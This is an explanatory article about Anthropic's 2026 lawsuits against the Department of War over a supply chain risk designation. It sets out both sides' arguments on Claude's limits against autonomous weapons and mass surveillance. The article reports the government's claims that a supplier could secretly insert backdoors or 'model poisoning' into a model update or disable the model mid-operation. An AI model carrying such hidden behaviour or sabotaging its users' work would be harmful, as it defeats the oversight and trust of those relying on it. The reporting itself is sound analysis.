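# Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon over its supply chain risk designation

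## How a contract dispute led to two lawsuits

On March 9, 2026, the artificial intelligence company Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the US Department of War, as the executive branch has called the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, since September 2025. The Department had declared the company a "supply chain risk", which in federal law means, roughly, the danger that someone sabotages or manipulates technology that the government buys. Anthropic wrote in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it knew of no American company that had received that label before.

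The dispute behind the designation was about contract terms. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model. Such a program learns patterns from huge amounts of data and can then answer questions, write code or, with the right tools, carry out tasks largely by itself. The Department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to nearly all of that but kept two limits, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

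### Claude in the military, 2024 to 2025

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found this history undisputed. The agencies mostly got access through other companies, which built Claude into products they sold to the government. In March 2025, the Department of War began using Claude Gov, a set of versions that Anthropic makes for national security customers. These versions refuse fewer requests than the commercial product.

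The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets the Department's contractors, reviewed Anthropic for 18 months before granting it the Top Secret facility clearance it needed to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude passed the government's security review for cloud services at the highest level for unclassified work. A month later the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the Department's work. The office gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, arranged to offer Claude to all three branches.

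Anthropic's customers accept a usage policy, which lists things they promise not to do with Claude. The Department's version was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for instance, but it always prohibited the two uses that later led to the dispute. These limits were only promises in a contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Department did with the model.

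### The talks and the deadline

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Department began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic it must remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the Department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, citing concerns about Claude's reliability and Americans' civil liberties.

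The disagreement began over one new deal. By Anthropic's account, the Department extended its demand later in 2025 to every deployment of Claude, including existing ones. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to add "any lawful use" language to all of the Department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. After that, exempting Anthropic would have required an exception to the Secretary's written policy.

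From December 4 onward, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, privately exchanged emails and draft contract language. The tone stayed respectful, and Amodei offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one. The public exchanges were harsher. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for a hard line against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he gave an interview on the subject to the *New York Times* on February 12. Newspapers reported both sides' positions from unnamed sources. In mid-February, an unnamed source inside the Department told the news site Axios that the Pentagon was close to cutting its ties with Anthropic and would make the company "pay a price".

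On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei in person. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was there too, and the government has not disputed her description of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries "understandable", but he said that the Department had plenty of other vendors, none of whom had raised such worries or would ever hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. At the end he set a deadline. If Anthropic had not accepted the "all lawful uses" term by 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, from everyone affiliated with the Department and from other agencies. (The complaint has 5:01 p.m., which is what a Pentagon official told the press.)

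Hegseth also said the Department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel private companies to supply what national defense requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, because a supply chain designation treats a product as too risky to buy, while invoking the Act would have treated Claude as essential to the country.

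Amodei answered in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he kept the two limits, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Department what it had asked for. He promised to help with a smooth transition to another provider if the Department dropped Anthropic.

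### What the government did, and whom it bound

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted a statement on his social network, Truth Social, which the courts and parties call the Presidential Directive. He wrote that the United States would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. He said Anthropic had made a "DISASTROUS MISTAKE" in trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Department of War into obeying the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution, and that its selfishness was putting American lives at risk. He ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and said the government would not do business with the company again. Agencies that already relied on Claude, including the Department of War, had six months to phase it out. If Anthropic was unhelpful in that time, Trump threatened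 to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" against it, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow".

Hegseth then posted on X at 5:14 p.m., a few minutes after the deadline. His post, the Hegseth Directive, accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" (a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI). He wrote that the company's real aim was "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed his Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he immediately barred every "contractor, supplier, or partner that does business with the United States military" from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic was to keep serving the Department for up to six months, until a "better and more patriotic service" could take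 over. Hegseth ended the post by calling the decision final.

Civilian agencies began complying within hours. GSA suspended Claude on the platform where agencies try out AI models and ended its government-wide agreement with Anthropic. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day, and State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic. On Monday, March 2, the Treasury announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security, the Securities and Exchange Commission and others cut or suspended access around the same time.

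Meanwhile, Michael and Amodei were still trading drafts. On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote about the latest contract language, "I think we are very close here." At 8:48 that evening, Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, both dated March 3, that put the designation into legal form.

One letter relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), which lets the Pentagon keep risky sources out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for the command of forces. The other relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), part of a 2018 procurement security law under which federal agencies generally may exclude risky suppliers. In almost the same words, both letters state that using Anthropic's products presents a supply chain risk, that excluding them is necessary to protect national security, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The law firm Mayer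 Brown (2026) noted that the designation covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. It took effect immediately and had no end date.

The Section 3252 letter was two pages long and gave Anthropic 30 days to ask for reconsideration. Its only stated reasons repeated the statute's wording. The Department's reasoning was in a four-page memorandum that Michael had approved on March 2, which Anthropic did not see until after it sued. On March 5, the Department's Chief Information Officer gave all of the Department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

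People often speak of all this as one ban. It was several, and they differed a good deal in reach:

| Action | Whom it bound | What it required | Where Anthropic challenged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Directive, February 27 | Every federal agency | Stop using Anthropic's technology, at once or after a phase-out of six months | California |
| Hegseth Directive, February 27 | The Department of War, and every company that does business with the military | The Department: designate Anthropic. The companies: end all commercial activity with it | California |
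| Designation under Section 3252, dated March 3 | The Department's buyers, and contractors that supply its national security systems | Keep Anthropic out of those systems, as contractor or subcontractor | California |
| Designation under Section 4713, dated March 3 | The Department's buyers, and contractors in the purchases that the 2018 law covers | Keep Anthropic's products out of those purchases, subcontracts included | D.C. Circuit |

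The Presidential Directive applied to agencies, and the Section 3252 letter dealt with information technology for national security systems. Neither affected a firm that, for example, sells boots to the Army and uses Claude to answer customers' email. The Hegseth Directive, read literally, made such a firm choose between using Claude and selling to the Army. Judge Lin later called this part of Hegseth's post a "secondary boycott", the term for pressure on a target's business partners to cut it off.

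### Why there are two suits

A company that believes a federal agency has broken the law normally sues in a district court, the trial level of the federal system. It relies mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies make decisions. Under the Act, a court may set aside an agency's final action if the agency exceeded its legal authority, skipped a required procedure or acted in a way that was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The judge reviews the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided, to determine whether they allowed the agency's decision, rather than making the decision again herself.

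Congress set a different route for challenges under Section 4713. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company notified of an exclusion under the 2018 law has 60 days to file a petition for review with the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. A petition for review asks an appeals court to examine an agency's decision without a trial court hearing the case first. Under the statute, only the D.C. Circuit may hear such a challenge.

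Section 3252 has no such clause, so the challenge to that designation belonged in a district court. The complaints about Trump's order and the civilian agencies that carried it out also belonged there, because they did not depend on Section 4713. Since the Department had invoked both statutes, Anthropic could not bring its whole case in one court. It told each court about the other suit in a footnote.

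Anthropic filed the California case, No. 26-cv-01996, in the Northern District of California, where it has its headquarters. The suit names 18 federal agencies and 17 of their heads as defendants, but not the President. The D.C. Circuit case, No. 26-1049, names only the Department of War and Hegseth. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that going to court was "a necessary step to protect our business, our customers, and our partners", and that the company would keep looking for a resolution, including through talks with the government. The Department declined to comment.

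### What Anthropic asked for

The California complaint has five counts:

1. **Section 3252 and the Administrative Procedure Act**, against the Department and Hegseth: the designation and the ban on contractors went beyond the statute, skipped its procedures and had no rational explanation.
2. **First Amendment**, against all defendants: the government retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety and for pressing them on the government.
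3. **Separation of powers**, against all defendants: neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave the President the power to issue his directive. (Lawyers call such an act *ultra vires*, beyond one's powers.)
4. **Fifth Amendment**, against all defendants: the government damaged Anthropic's reputation, contracts and trade without proper notice or a hearing, and so without due process of law.
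5. **Section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act**, against the agencies: they imposed sanctions that no law authorized.

Anthropic asked the court to declare the actions unlawful, cancel the Hegseth Directive and the letter that carried it out, and permanently bar the defendants from enforcing any of the measures. It also wanted the agencies to withdraw the instructions they had already issued and tell their staff to disregard them. It sought no money apart from legal costs, and it did not ask the court to make anyone buy Claude. Anthropic conceded in the complaint that the Department may end its contract and go to a competitor as long as it follows the law, and wrote that such a step "would have been unremarkable". It challenged everything the government had done beyond that.

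Anthropic's two-page *Petition for Review* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, describes the Section 4713 designation as retaliation under a pretext, in violation of the First and Fifth Amendments. It also argues that the decision was arbitrary, lacked support in the administrative record, violated required procedures and exceeded the Department's authority. Anthropic therefore brought its constitutional retaliation claim in both courts, challenging different government actions in each.

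### From filing to judgment

Lawsuits take months, and Anthropic said that it was losing business by the day. It therefore asked each court for temporary protection.

In a district court, that protection is a preliminary injunction, an order early in a case that bars the defendant from doing something until the court rules on the case. The plaintiff must show, among other things, that it will probably win and that without the order it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. Judge Lin granted an injunction on March 26 that blocked the two directives and the Section 3252 designation and restored the situation that existed before the posts of February 27. The Department could still stop using Claude and switch to other AI providers by lawful means.

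A company that challenges an agency directly in an appeals court can ask for a stay, which suspends the agency's decision while the judges review it. Anthropic applied for one on March 11. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 but agreed to speed up the case, and it heard oral argument on May 19. So that spring, one designation was blocked while a nearly identical one was in force.

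Neither case had a trial. In California, the government handed over its administrative record, and both sides then moved for summary judgment, a final ruling a judge can make on the law alone when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. The D.C. Circuit did not need that step because judges decide a petition for review on the agency's record from the start. In June, the D.C. Circuit joined another petition, No. 26-1162, to the original one.

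On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, ruling against the Presidential Directive, the Hegseth Directive and the designation under Section 3252. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Department's other designation, under Section 4713 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by all of that court's active judges.

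## Anthropic's case for keeping two limits on Claude

### What the limits covered

Anthropic's usage policy for the Department always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to company evidence quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Both phrases cover broad subjects, and Anthropic did not always word the limits the same way.

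In its complaint, Anthropic described the weapons limit as a ban on lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, instead wrote of "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and both choose and attack their targets. A drone that uses AI to find a target but waits for a soldier to approve the shot falls outside that definition. Amodei did not object to such weapons, and called the partly autonomous ones now used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy".

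The surveillance limit barred only bulk surveillance of Americans. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. On its face, then, the limit did not stop the Department from using Claude to investigate a particular American it suspected of spying.

Anthropic allowed the military many uses that it refuses other customers. Its public policy forbids people to exploit weaknesses in computer systems, design weapons or put anyone under surveillance without consent. The Department's version permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. An addendum for government customers requires that agencies have collected the foreign intelligence lawfully. Amodei said the Department was also already using Claude for operational planning, so Anthropic was not refusing to help the military fight.

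The wording left some hard cases open, including missile defense, which caused an early dispute. In December 2025, Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States that Anthropic's models could help stop. Amodei's answer outraged Michael, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The two sides later gave "starkly different accounts" of a discussion about such an attack, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Michael told the California court that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. In its main D.C. Circuit filing, *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic denied ever asking for an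 approval role in the Department's operations. By late February, it was telling reporters that the military could use Claude for missile defense.

Both accounts may describe the same offer. A supplier that promises to consider exceptions probably thinks it is being flexible, but an officer with a few minutes to act would take that promise to mean he has to phone a company for permission.

### The argument about weapons

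Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons starts from how a language model works. Claude picks its words at random from among the likely ones rather than following fixed rules, so the same prompt can produce two different replies, and either may be wrong. Anthropic conceded in its complaint that models also sometimes give false information with full confidence. The risk grows when a model acts through tools with little supervision, because nobody checks one step before it takes the next. An analyst can check a summary from Claude against the sources, but nobody can check the targets an autonomous weapon selects before it fires at them.

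Amodei told Michael by email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic was concerned that a mistake could contribute to the death of American troops or civilians. An error rate that is acceptable in office work would be much too high for that use.

The company had little direct evidence about Claude in this role because it had never trained or tested the model for it. Amodei's statement gives no failure rate, and his argument rests on how language models behave in general. That seems a sound reason for a manufacturer to refuse to vouch for its product, though it does not show that Claude would do worse than other targeting software or frightened soldiers. The government hardly disputed the general weaknesses of these models. Michael warned in his March 2 memorandum that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to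 manipulation", and Judge Lin listed as an undisputed fact that models like Claude can depart from their makers' goals.

Amodei presented this limit as temporary. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he offered to work with the Department on research to make them more reliable. He said the Department had not accepted the offer.

Anthropic also had concerns beyond reliability. In his statement, Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons without proper oversight cannot exercise the judgment that professional troops do. In his January essay, he called for "bright red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Anthropic told the California court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Better models would not remove these concerns, because even if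 Claude never missed a target, a government could still misuse an army that needs no soldiers to agree to its orders. So the Department had some grounds for reading the limit as more than a product warning, even though Amodei's emails mostly presented it as one.

### The argument about surveillance

Amodei's main argument on surveillance was that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", as he wrote to Michael.

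Amodei noted in his statement that federal agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record usually reveals little, and until recently agencies had far more of them than their staff could read. Amodei argued that AI removes this obstacle because it can combine "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, for a whole population at once. In a passage of his January essay quoted by The Argument, he wrote that huge volumes of information could be "transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated" by an AI, which gives a government a reason to collect still more.

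Each purchase can be as legal as it was before, but AI makes the data easier to use. The difficulty of using it used to protect people's privacy even where no judge or statute did. Amodei wrote that to the extent such surveillance was legal, this was because the law had "not yet caught up" with AI.

Anthropic's other argument was technical. The company warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". If an analyst asked Claude to trace a foreign suspect's contacts, for example, it might search the records of every American who had ever called the same number, without being asked to and perhaps without anyone noticing. Anthropic also contended that AI surveillance is more prone to error than older methods and that each error does more damage. It offered no measurements to support this, and here too it had never tested Claude for this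 use.

The premise about the law has better support. In an amicus brief, two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, described how much data the Department and other agencies collect (ACLU, 2026). They argued that applying AI to this data can invade privacy, discourage people from speaking freely and make discriminatory profiling easier, and that existing law does not protect Americans well enough. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) also points to a lack of federal limits on what the government may do with data that anyone can buy.

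### What Anthropic offered in the talks

Amodei's emails to Michael, made public on June 30, 2026, show how the talks stalled over the two limits after Anthropic had given way on most other restrictions.

In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped Anthropic was getting closer to a "revised POV". Amodei restated the limits in a long email on January 15, writing that his proposed guardrails came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He added that the company was not "second-guessing" how the Department runs its operations. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

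Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) shows that Amodei tried again on February 15, suggesting that some of Anthropic's intent had "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". But the two sides disagreed about more than wording. Amodei pointed out to Michael that US law permits domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not have given Anthropic what it wanted. The day before the designation, he objected that the Department's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the same complaint in public, saying that the wording the Department called a compromise would have let the Department disregard the safeguards at will.

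The two sides may nevertheless have come close to a deal. *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, infers from Michael's email of March 4 that only the wording on domestic surveillance was still open. The email is short and does not state this explicitly. If the inference is right, the two sides had largely settled the weapons question by the time Hegseth's letters reached Anthropic.

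Amodei also made it easy, at least in his public statements, for the Department to leave. He wrote that choosing contractors who share its vision was "the Department's prerogative", and that Claude would stay available on the "expansive terms" Anthropic had proposed, for as long as the military needed it. After the formal designations arrived, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, until the Department had moved to another provider or the government made the company stop. In the same statement, he apologized for the tone of an internal post attacking the Department and OpenAI, which had been leaked to the press the day before.

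Michael disputed Amodei's claim that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations." In his memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations, although their contract clearly allowed that use. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that sells operational software to the Department. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation. The government also does not dispute that Amodei told the Department, before February 27, that Anthropic had no objection. Amodei's claim therefore holds up if an objection means a protest by the company. But someone at Anthropic does seem to have asked a question, and the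 Department understandably disliked hearing about it from another supplier.

### The legal theory

Anthropic argued that the government may disagree with the company, reject its terms and stop buying Claude, but may not punish it for its views on AI safety, whether it voiced them in public or in negotiations. It did not ask the courts to decide whether its limits were wise. On this theory, the Department could have broken the law in what it did after the negotiations even if it was right about every point in them. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic wrote that if it and the Department cannot agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together". It relied on the First Amendment and on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a 2024 case about a New York regulator who allegedly pressed insurers to drop the gun-rights group because of its advocacy. The Supreme Court held there that officials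 may not use the power of the state "to punish or suppress" speech they dislike.

### Did law and policy already cover these uses?

If the Department could not lawfully do the things Anthropic feared, the limits would have been unnecessary. This objection is stronger for weapons than for surveillance.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the Department test them under realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the military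 fields them. The testing requirement bears on Anthropic's worry about reliability, because a weapon that depended on an unreliable Claude ought to fail the tests.

Still, the directive gives less protection than Anthropic's limit would have. "Appropriate" human judgment does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander could decide to send out a weapon that then picks its own targets, which Anthropic wanted to rule out. The directive is also only Department policy. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, and a Secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Hegseth's January memorandum on AI, which contained the "any lawful use" clause, also had a subsection on "responsible AI" under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". A company that read it might reasonably have doubted how long the older safeguards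 would last.

Michael rejected Amodei's attempt to treat defensive weapons differently, writing that there was "no distinction in our world" between them and offensive ones. He had a practical point, since a system that can shoot down an incoming missile may also be able to shoot down an airliner. Yet the directive makes such a distinction, in language that a contract could have borrowed. It exempts some autonomous systems from the senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, an operator supervises them, and they target objects such as missiles rather than people.

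The existing rules on surveillance are patchier. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker. This is the gap Amodei described, and Axios reported that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, as first announced, did not explicitly close it.

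Some lawyers think the law already prohibits more than Amodei assumed. Dorf, who teaches law at Cornell, argues in *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies* that mass surveillance may violate the Fourth Amendment and that autonomous weapons may violate customary international law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. He still thinks Anthropic had sound reasons to want explicit exceptions in its contract instead of relying on those legal limits.

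One such reason is that people can rarely enforce the law against a secret program. In 2013 the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to a federal surveillance law because the people who sued could not show that the government would intercept their own communications. Under an "all lawful uses" term, the Department's lawyers would also be the first to decide what was lawful. An explicit ban would at least have given them a clearer rule to apply, and it would have given Anthropic a right of its own to act if the Department broke that rule.

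That right would have been less useful than it may seem, because Anthropic could not see what the Department did with Claude. Anthropic would have had to rely on the Department's honesty, or on a leak, to find out.

### Should a company set such limits?

The government's deeper objection is about who decides how the military uses AI. Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026) quotes Michael as arguing that a company cannot sell AI to the Department and then keep it from doing "Department of War things". Hegseth complained of "unelected tech executives". In court, according to Lawfare's summary, the government was concerned that Anthropic might build guardrails into Claude to put its "private view of morality" into effect.

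There is a serious democratic argument against Anthropic's position. Voters can remove a President, and Congress can outlaw the purchase of location data. Amodei noted that the practice had met opposition from both parties in Congress, but Congress had not banned it. Anthropic was asking for by contract what critics of these purchases had failed to get by legislation. Michael was also right that the company's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", as Amodei's own account of the surveillance gap shows.

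This was harder to dismiss because Claude was reportedly the only frontier model (one of the most capable AI models) on the Department's classified systems when Anthropic sued. If a military has only one supplier for something it needs, that supplier's contract terms can start to work like public policy.

Anthropic answered that it had never tried to make military decisions. Amodei wrote that the two limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A customer knows such terms before it signs and can plan around them. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic added that it had never supplied a model to anyone without a usage policy, and that the Department had not objected to the two limits when it began using Claude Gov. It also said that Amodei knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation. The distinction between general rules and decisions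 in the field is fair, but it only works if nobody has to ask for exceptions during an operation. Anthropic blurred that distinction if Michael's account of December 4 is accurate.

The company's better answer is that the Department could reject the limits. A limit in a contract binds only a buyer that accepts it and covers only the seller's own product, whereas nobody can decline the rules Congress makes. Anthropic's refusal would not have prevented the Department from buying or building another model for mass surveillance. Switching would have taken time, and under Amodei's offer the two limits would have stayed in place until the switch was complete. But by Hegseth's own account, the Department had plenty of other vendors.

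## The government's case for excluding Anthropic

If the Department had plenty of other vendors, as Hegseth said, it had a good reason to stop buying Claude, but it needed a further reason to call Anthropic a national security danger and to keep Claude out of other companies' military work. The government relied on a principle about who controls the armed forces and a prediction that Anthropic might tamper with Claude.

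### The demand for "any lawful use"

In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum issued on January 9 (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth described military AI as a race and told his staff to build an "AI-first" fighting force. He listed projects that would use AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) and would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. He wrote that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment" (that a model does not quite do what people intend).

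The "any lawful use" clause comes near the end, in the subsection on "responsible AI". Hegseth told the Department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He treated suppliers' usage policies as a matter for contracts and did not call those suppliers a security risk. The 180 days he set ran until July 8, more than four months after the deadline he later gave Anthropic.

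Hegseth made the democratic argument for the clause in his post of February 27, writing that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces. On this view, Congress decides what the military may do, the President and his appointees choose among the lawful options, and a supplier that forbids one of those options takes part in a decision it was not elected to make.

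The clause also made it easier to switch models. Hegseth wanted systems built so that the Department could quickly replace components, and he wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer would have to know which company's model was running before giving it a task, and a switch could rule out a task that had been allowed the day before.

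These arguments justify rejecting Anthropic's terms, but they do not establish that Anthropic is likely to commit sabotage, which is the main concern of both supply chain statutes. The government relied on Michael's memorandum to argue that Anthropic posed that risk.

### The Michael memo, step by step

Michael approved his four pages on March 2, three days after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. He was also the Department's chief negotiator with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Section 3252 designation rests on no other analysis. (The record also contains a vendor's due diligence report from February 26, but Judge Lin found no evidence in it of the dangers Michael described.)

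Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic grew from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to "an unacceptable national security threat" while the two sides were talking, and he gave a reason for each increase.

Michael first argued that AI models are opaque, so a buyer cannot read one as it might read ordinary computer code. He wrote that the Department would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways into a system). He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. Claude might also "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and a new version might contain an unapproved change that testers would struggle to find. Michael did not explain how Anthropic could reach a model already running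 on the Department's systems, and the government later stopped relying on that danger.

Michael's next argument concerned the contract. He wrote that by insisting on terms stricter than the law, "Anthropic seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and he concluded that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. "Veto" is a strange word for this, because a customer that has promised not to do something can still do it, and the supplier can then complain, sue or end the contract. The terms matter more to Michael's argument as a possible motive for interference, because he expected that if Anthropic ever interfered, it would do so when it believed the Department had broken the terms.

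Third, the government accused Anthropic of having asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". This would be much more serious than a usage policy, because a commander would have to wait for an answer from a company that is not responsible for the outcome of the battle.

Michael also wrote that in the final weeks Anthropic had used the talks for public relations and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He listed public statements by Amodei and others at the company among his reasons for distrust. A military buyer has some reason to worry about a supplier that discusses private negotiations with the press. But the Department's own officials had also been talking to reporters, and an interview about AI safety does not obviously make secret tampering more likely. Judge Lin treated this part of the memorandum as direct evidence that the government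 was punishing speech.

Finally, the government complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. To Michael, this meant the dispute now involved an actual use of Claude, not just hypothetical ones.

Two senior officials responsible for acquisitions and information systems adopted Michael's reasoning in their March 3 recommendation to Hegseth. According to Anthropic's brief in the D.C. Circuit, they called the usage restrictions themselves a significant security risk and wrote that Anthropic might be able to manipulate Claude.

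### The December meeting and the remark about an operation

Michael gave more detail on the approval role and the questioned operation only after Anthropic sued, in sworn declarations dated March 17 and March 24.

Michael's evidence for the approval role was the December 4 meeting and the real-time calls that he said Anthropic had required for exceptions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. If Michael's account is right, the Department had a fair objection, because requiring a call for an exception works much like a veto until the call ends.

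Anthropic disputes that account. It told the D.C. Circuit that during the months of talks, the Department never expressed concern that the company might take technical steps to disrupt the military. Michael gave his sworn description of the December 4 meeting more than three months after it took place, and he had spent most of that time trading contract drafts with Amodei. So the Department does not seem to have understood whatever Anthropic said at the meeting as a threat at the time.

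The remark about an operation is harder to assess because the public record contains so little of it. In his March 17 declaration, Michael relied on the unnamed executive's comment to a software supplier. But Amodei gave the Department an undisputed assurance that Anthropic had no objection.

Judge Lin treated the episode as a single comment that led to no action. But the D.C. Circuit's majority, in the opinion upholding the Section 4713 designation, wrote that a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas. It found that the dispute left the Department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". The courts had separate records, which may explain some of the difference.

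If the majority's description is right, this is probably the best fact in the government's case. Anthropic maintained that its two limits were broad categories that a customer could plan around. A disagreement about their meaning during an operation would show that they were less clear than that, and that the Department might not discover the problem until an operation was under way. By Judge Lin's account, however, someone asked an awkward question and the chief executive then settled it in the Department's favor.

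### How the defense changed between March and the summer

In his March 17 declaration, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or even shut it off before or during a military operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk that arises when Anthropic delivers a new version of the model.

The government's lawyers kept to this narrower argument in their summary judgment briefs. They called the threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behavior into a new version of Claude before delivering it. They wrote that whether the company could access Claude after delivery was "not DoW's true concern". They conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other opaque AI model, but said Anthropic was different because the Department "cannot trust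 Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models".

The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic. Its lawyers stopped defending that order and asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote.

Judge Lin saw these changes as a sign that the government's stated reasons were not the real ones. A more charitable reading is that the government's lawyers dropped a claim they could not support, as lawyers should, and kept one that had been there from the beginning. Michael had already warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "in advance", as well as in the middle of an operation, so they did not invent the theory of a tampered update for the lawsuit. But the claim they dropped, about changes during an operation, was the more frightening one and took up most of Michael's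 technical argument.

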